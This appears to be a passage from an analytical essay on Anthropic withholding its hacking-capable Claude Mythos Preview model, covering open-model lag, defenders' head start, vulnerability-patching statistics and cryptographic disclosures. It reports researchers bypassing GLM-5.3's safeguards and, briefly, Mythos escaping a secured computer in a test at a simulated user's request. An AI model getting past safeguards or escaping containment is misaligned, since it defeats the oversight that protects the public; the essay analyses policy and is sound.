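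Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability, with an average lag of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The extra two or three months for hacking may be partly due to withholding, since nobody could distil a model they couldn't use. But closed models had also just made an unusually large jump in hacking, which would have lengthened the lag even if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale.

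### How much of the gap was delay

Anthropic's realistic alternative to withholding Mythos Preview in April was to sell access to the model behind the safeguards the company had at the time, since it was never going to publish the weights. Five to seven months is therefore the most that withholding could have delayed an attacker. The actual delay depends on which of those safeguards the attacker could have bypassed.

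- An attacker who could break the safeguards of April but not the stronger ones on Fable 5 had to wait for GLM-5.3. For this group the delay was almost five months.
- An attacker skilled enough to break both sets of safeguards had to wait only until Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, which was nine weeks.
- An attacker who could break neither would have had to wait for GLM-5.3 in any case. Withholding made no difference to this group, unless selling Mythos Preview in April would have helped a rival to distil it and publish an open model sooner.

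Nobody has measured how large these groups are. The group with the longest delay may be fairly large, because Anthropic's automated attacker did far better against the company's usual safeguards than against those on Fable 5. But I am inferring this from a single test on simple tasks, and a determined criminal might do better than the automated attacker against either set of safeguards.

GLM-5.3's safeguards hardly change these dates. Z.ai promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it could not enforce this on downloaded copies. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The safety non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks, according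 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

It is less clear whether attackers have switched to GLM-5.3. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month since its release, and argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if an open-weight Mythos had been available in April. By the end of October, after a wave of critical software flaws had come to light, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he was "nervous" about that view. More reported flaws could mean that defenders are searching harder, and the reports don't show which model an attacker used, if any.

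### The cases compared

The gap in this table is the time from when the holder announced or acknowledged the capability to when others could first use a similar one without the holder's restrictions. Evidence for substitution has to show that people used an alternative, not just that one existed.

| Case | Gap | Likely route | Evidence for substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search, from 2011 | Most of a decade, to Clearview AI | Published research | Strong: hundreds of police agencies used Clearview |
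| GPT-2, 2019 | Six months, to a student copy | Replication from a published method | Weak: copies existed, but little is known about their use |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 23 months, to OPT-175B | Replication, after incremental research by others | Weak: mainly researchers got the copy |
| DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti, 2022 | Two to four and a half months to Stable Diffusion, eleven from Imagen to IF | Independent research, then open publication | Strong: many people used Stable Diffusion for images the closed services blocked |
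| Voice Engine, 2024 | None, because rivals were already selling voice cloning | Rivals' products | Strong that substitutes were easy to get, weak that withholding sent people to them |
| VASA-1, 2024 | Seven months, to a possibly weaker system | Replication from a published method | Weak: the code was public, but its use is unknown |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Almost five months to GLM-5.3, or six to seven by Epoch AI's lag | A rival's own development, perhaps with some distillation | Moderate: testers built real attacks with GLM-5.3, but few known attacks involve it |

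## What the waiting time was used for and what it cost

Defenders had almost five months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A head start that long can be worth having if defenders fix enough flaws before attackers can find them.

### How a head start runs out

Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new model can find. The developer gives the model only to defenders, who find 100 flaws a week. The defenders' head start will end by week 20, when another company will publish an equally good open-weight model. It will end sooner if the developer releases its own model without safeguards before then.

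| Developer's wait | Flaws found by then | Open when attackers get the capability, at 20 patches a week | The same, at 60 patches a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 500 | 900 | 700 |
| 10 weeks | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |
| 17 weeks | 1,000 | 660 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| 30 weeks | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |

In general, if software contains *N* flaws and defenders find *d* and patch *p* a week, about *N* − *T* × min(*d*, *p*) are still open after *T* weeks, down to zero. Waiting stops helping after 17 weeks if patching is fast, because no flaws are left to fix, and after 20 weeks if it is slow, because attackers can then use the other company's model. Finding flaws twice as fast would not change the last two columns. If programmers add 20 new serious flaws a week, the slow patchers never reduce the total, however long the wait.

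Safeguards can extend defenders' head start over attackers. If the developer starts selling its model 10 weeks into a 20-week head start, with classifiers that attackers can't get past, defenders keep the remaining 10 weeks and many more of them can use the model.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, about six weeks into the project. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed, so outsiders mostly cannot verify that number.

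Anthropic published much more about the roughly 1,000 open-source projects it scanned itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as serious. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* applied the resulting 14% patch rate to the partners' 10,000 flaws, but that rate covers only these 530 flaws.

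A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much quicker. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of engineers held many defenders back more than not having Mythos Preview.

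Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard for the open-source work, covering flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces its totals for reports and patches as they stood in May. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures, which include flaws that its other models found.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
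| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check will be false alarms. But this programme still looks far more like the slow column of the example than the fast one.

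The best independent check comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In early June, Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard, showed only 27 as fixed. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity estimated that at its early pace Anthropic would need 2.4 years just to get all its findings to maintainers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) could not reconcile the dashboard's count of 421 patches, nearly five months into the project, with the ledger's 202. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

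Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the flaws it had checked were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The discrepancy is partly because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. That is a fair measure of the model's accuracy, but it overstates how much the reports helped.

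When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, most of the open-source work was unfinished. According to the latest figures then available, about 1,500 reported flaws had no known patch, including 455 of the 530 serious ones. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but not yet reported them, and more than 21,000 possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. At the later rate of patching, maintainers would have fixed only about 60 more between 22 May and the launch.

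Fable 5's classifiers blocked most attempts to find or exploit these flaws, so the model didn't necessarily expose them all to attack. Defenders kept their head start over attackers who couldn't get past the classifiers until GLM-5.3. By then the dashboard still showed only about 420 patches, which protect only the users who install them. On 27 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that defenders had "a limited window", which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described as a matter of months. Mozilla had used its head start well, but a few more months at the same pace would have made little difference to many volunteer projects.

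### The cryptographic findings

In July, Anthropic published cryptographic weaknesses instead of withholding them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publication gave criminals nothing to attack because neither finding affected any system in use.

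The next findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are based on different principles.

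The two companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, internal as well as commercial, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

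Secrecy harms defenders less here than it does with ordinary software. A maintainer can't fix a flaw without knowing what it is, but a bank can adopt the post-quantum standards without seeing the attack on the old ones. Still, the bank has to trust the companies and the government about how urgent the change is. The statement also has no condition for publishing the findings. Both companies gave a date for protecting themselves, but everyone else who uses the old cryptography may take much longer.

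The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its communications, wanted more than secrecy from the laboratories doing AI cryptography work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and limits on what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

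The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it cites an argument against one by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

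The HAWK signature scheme was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and Anthropic found a weakness in it before anyone depended on it. If companies stop looking for such weaknesses, some organisations may spend years replacing their current cryptography with a scheme that also turns out to be weak.

The argument for a pause is that a finding nobody has made can't leak. This matters when the finding would be worth stealing, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected foreign companies to do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Sam Altman of OpenAI nonetheless thought the government was right to decide how companies do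 such sensitive work.

### What people outside the chosen group lost

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill with software exploits, but the public had no access to any of its skills for nine weeks. Programmers, scientists and office workers had no use for exploits but still had to use a weaker model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes the company's view in June that models of this class were suggesting new hypotheses and speeding up the development of treatments. If so, the wait delayed some of that work too. Nobody has estimated the loss, and nine weeks on Opus 4.8 or its predecessors was not a serious hardship for most customers. A year's delay would have been much harder to defend on the same grounds.

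Defenders outside the group complained that they had to rely on weaker tools. One of Anthropic's partner banks, for example, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. In June, Anthropic enlarged the group from about 50 organisations to about 200, adding some in power, healthcare and communications. But it declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A hospital therefore couldn't easily find out whether the companies that made its software had scanned it with the model.

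The partners also learned about weaknesses before others did. At first they had confidentiality agreements, which Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* says they had requested. Anthropic later loosened these so that partners could share important findings more widely. Some secrecy was necessary, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it also gave the partners an advantage over competitors who had to wait for news. The terms limited partners to security work, so they couldn't use the model to get ahead in their other businesses.

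Anthropic could have reduced these inequalities by admitting more organisations, but that would have created more ways for the model to leak. In April, a small group from a private online forum got access to Mythos without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Only about 50 organisations were supposed to have it at the time. The head-start example suggests that organisations that can patch software used by millions of people should come first, because they speed up repair more than those that only want to check their own networks. Anthropic broadly followed this rule in choosing its first group, though this left the volunteer maintainers with a growing backlog of reports.

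### Was calling Mythos too dangerous a form of marketing?

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and that this had become common wisdom because journalists uncritically repeated Anthropic's claims. He was also suspicious of a report of so many flaws with so few patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

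Schneier has a point about finding flaws, since the evidence of an advantage there is weak. But the advantage in building attacks, the more dangerous skill, was real. The shortage of patches also has a less suspicious explanation, since maintainers were overloaded and many reports were only weeks old. Anthropic had good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy meant that it got publicity in April and May for claims that outsiders could mostly check only months later, if at all.

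The computer scientist David Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, took the opposite view the day after Anthropic's announcement. He thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 had felt like theatre because the company had nothing at stake, whereas Anthropic was holding back its best model even though it had a fast-growing business in coding agents and a fierce rival in OpenAI. Bau also argued that the danger had already appeared in the laboratory, citing the model's escape from a secured computer. That example is weaker than it sounds, because the simulated user had told the model to escape.

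Anthropic gave up nine weeks of selling its best model to the general public and offered defenders up to $100 million of free usage. It has not published an estimate of the lost sales, which may have been smaller than they look. Given its shortage of computing power in June, it might have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

Anthropic also gained financially over the same period. By early June it had raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion and filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026). Both sums far exceed what nine weeks of sales of one model could have brought in. Most of that value surely came from Anthropic's existing business and the abilities of its models, and nobody can tell how much the warnings added.

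Anthropic restricted the model to security work and later released Fable 5 with blocks that annoyed paying customers. This behaviour fits a real concern about misuse better than a pure marketing campaign, although the concern also turned out to be good for the company's reputation. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have announced that the model was dangerous and still sold it at a high price to any company willing to sign a contract.

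By autumn, caution had a clearer commercial value. When OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. A company in that position may withhold a capability for its shareholders' sake as well as the public's, which makes its motives harder to judge but also lowers the financial cost of restraint.

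### Does restraint spread?

The usual objection to one company waiting alone is that customers, revenue and talented staff go to less careful companies, which then determine how fast the industry moves. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause, and Soghoian makes a similar one about countries.

In his November essay, Amodei described an opposing force he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company can show that a responsible practice is workable and make competitors want to copy it. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the whole industry. His main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the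 practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

Amodei admits that staying in the lead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds everyone up. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view the second race doesn't make up for the first. He also pointed out that a company could set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz liked the hiring mechanism but warned that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants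 to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

Mowshowitz's objection about the lead is hard to answer with the Mythos case, since Anthropic could wait nine weeks partly because its model was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A second-place company would have risked more by waiting, but its release would also have done less to speed up its competitors.

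Clear evidence that a rival copied a delay would be a company holding back something it was ready to release and citing another company's example as the reason. The closest case is still Connor Leahy's decision not to publish his copy of GPT-2, but he was a student with no product to sell.

The evidence from large companies is weaker. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities five months after Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for such a model. Z.ai's two-week delay has no known link to Anthropic's example. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic later stopped general releases of new frontier models, each cited problems it had found itself, which are enough to explain both decisions. Amazon and Microsoft limited police use of face recognition in the same month, but both faced pressure from the same protests.

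Rivals seem to have copied the method of release. Safety frameworks spread after Anthropic published the first one, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now run trusted access schemes for security professionals. These practices let a company keep selling while it restricts the most dangerous uses, so copying them costs a company much less than copying a delay would.
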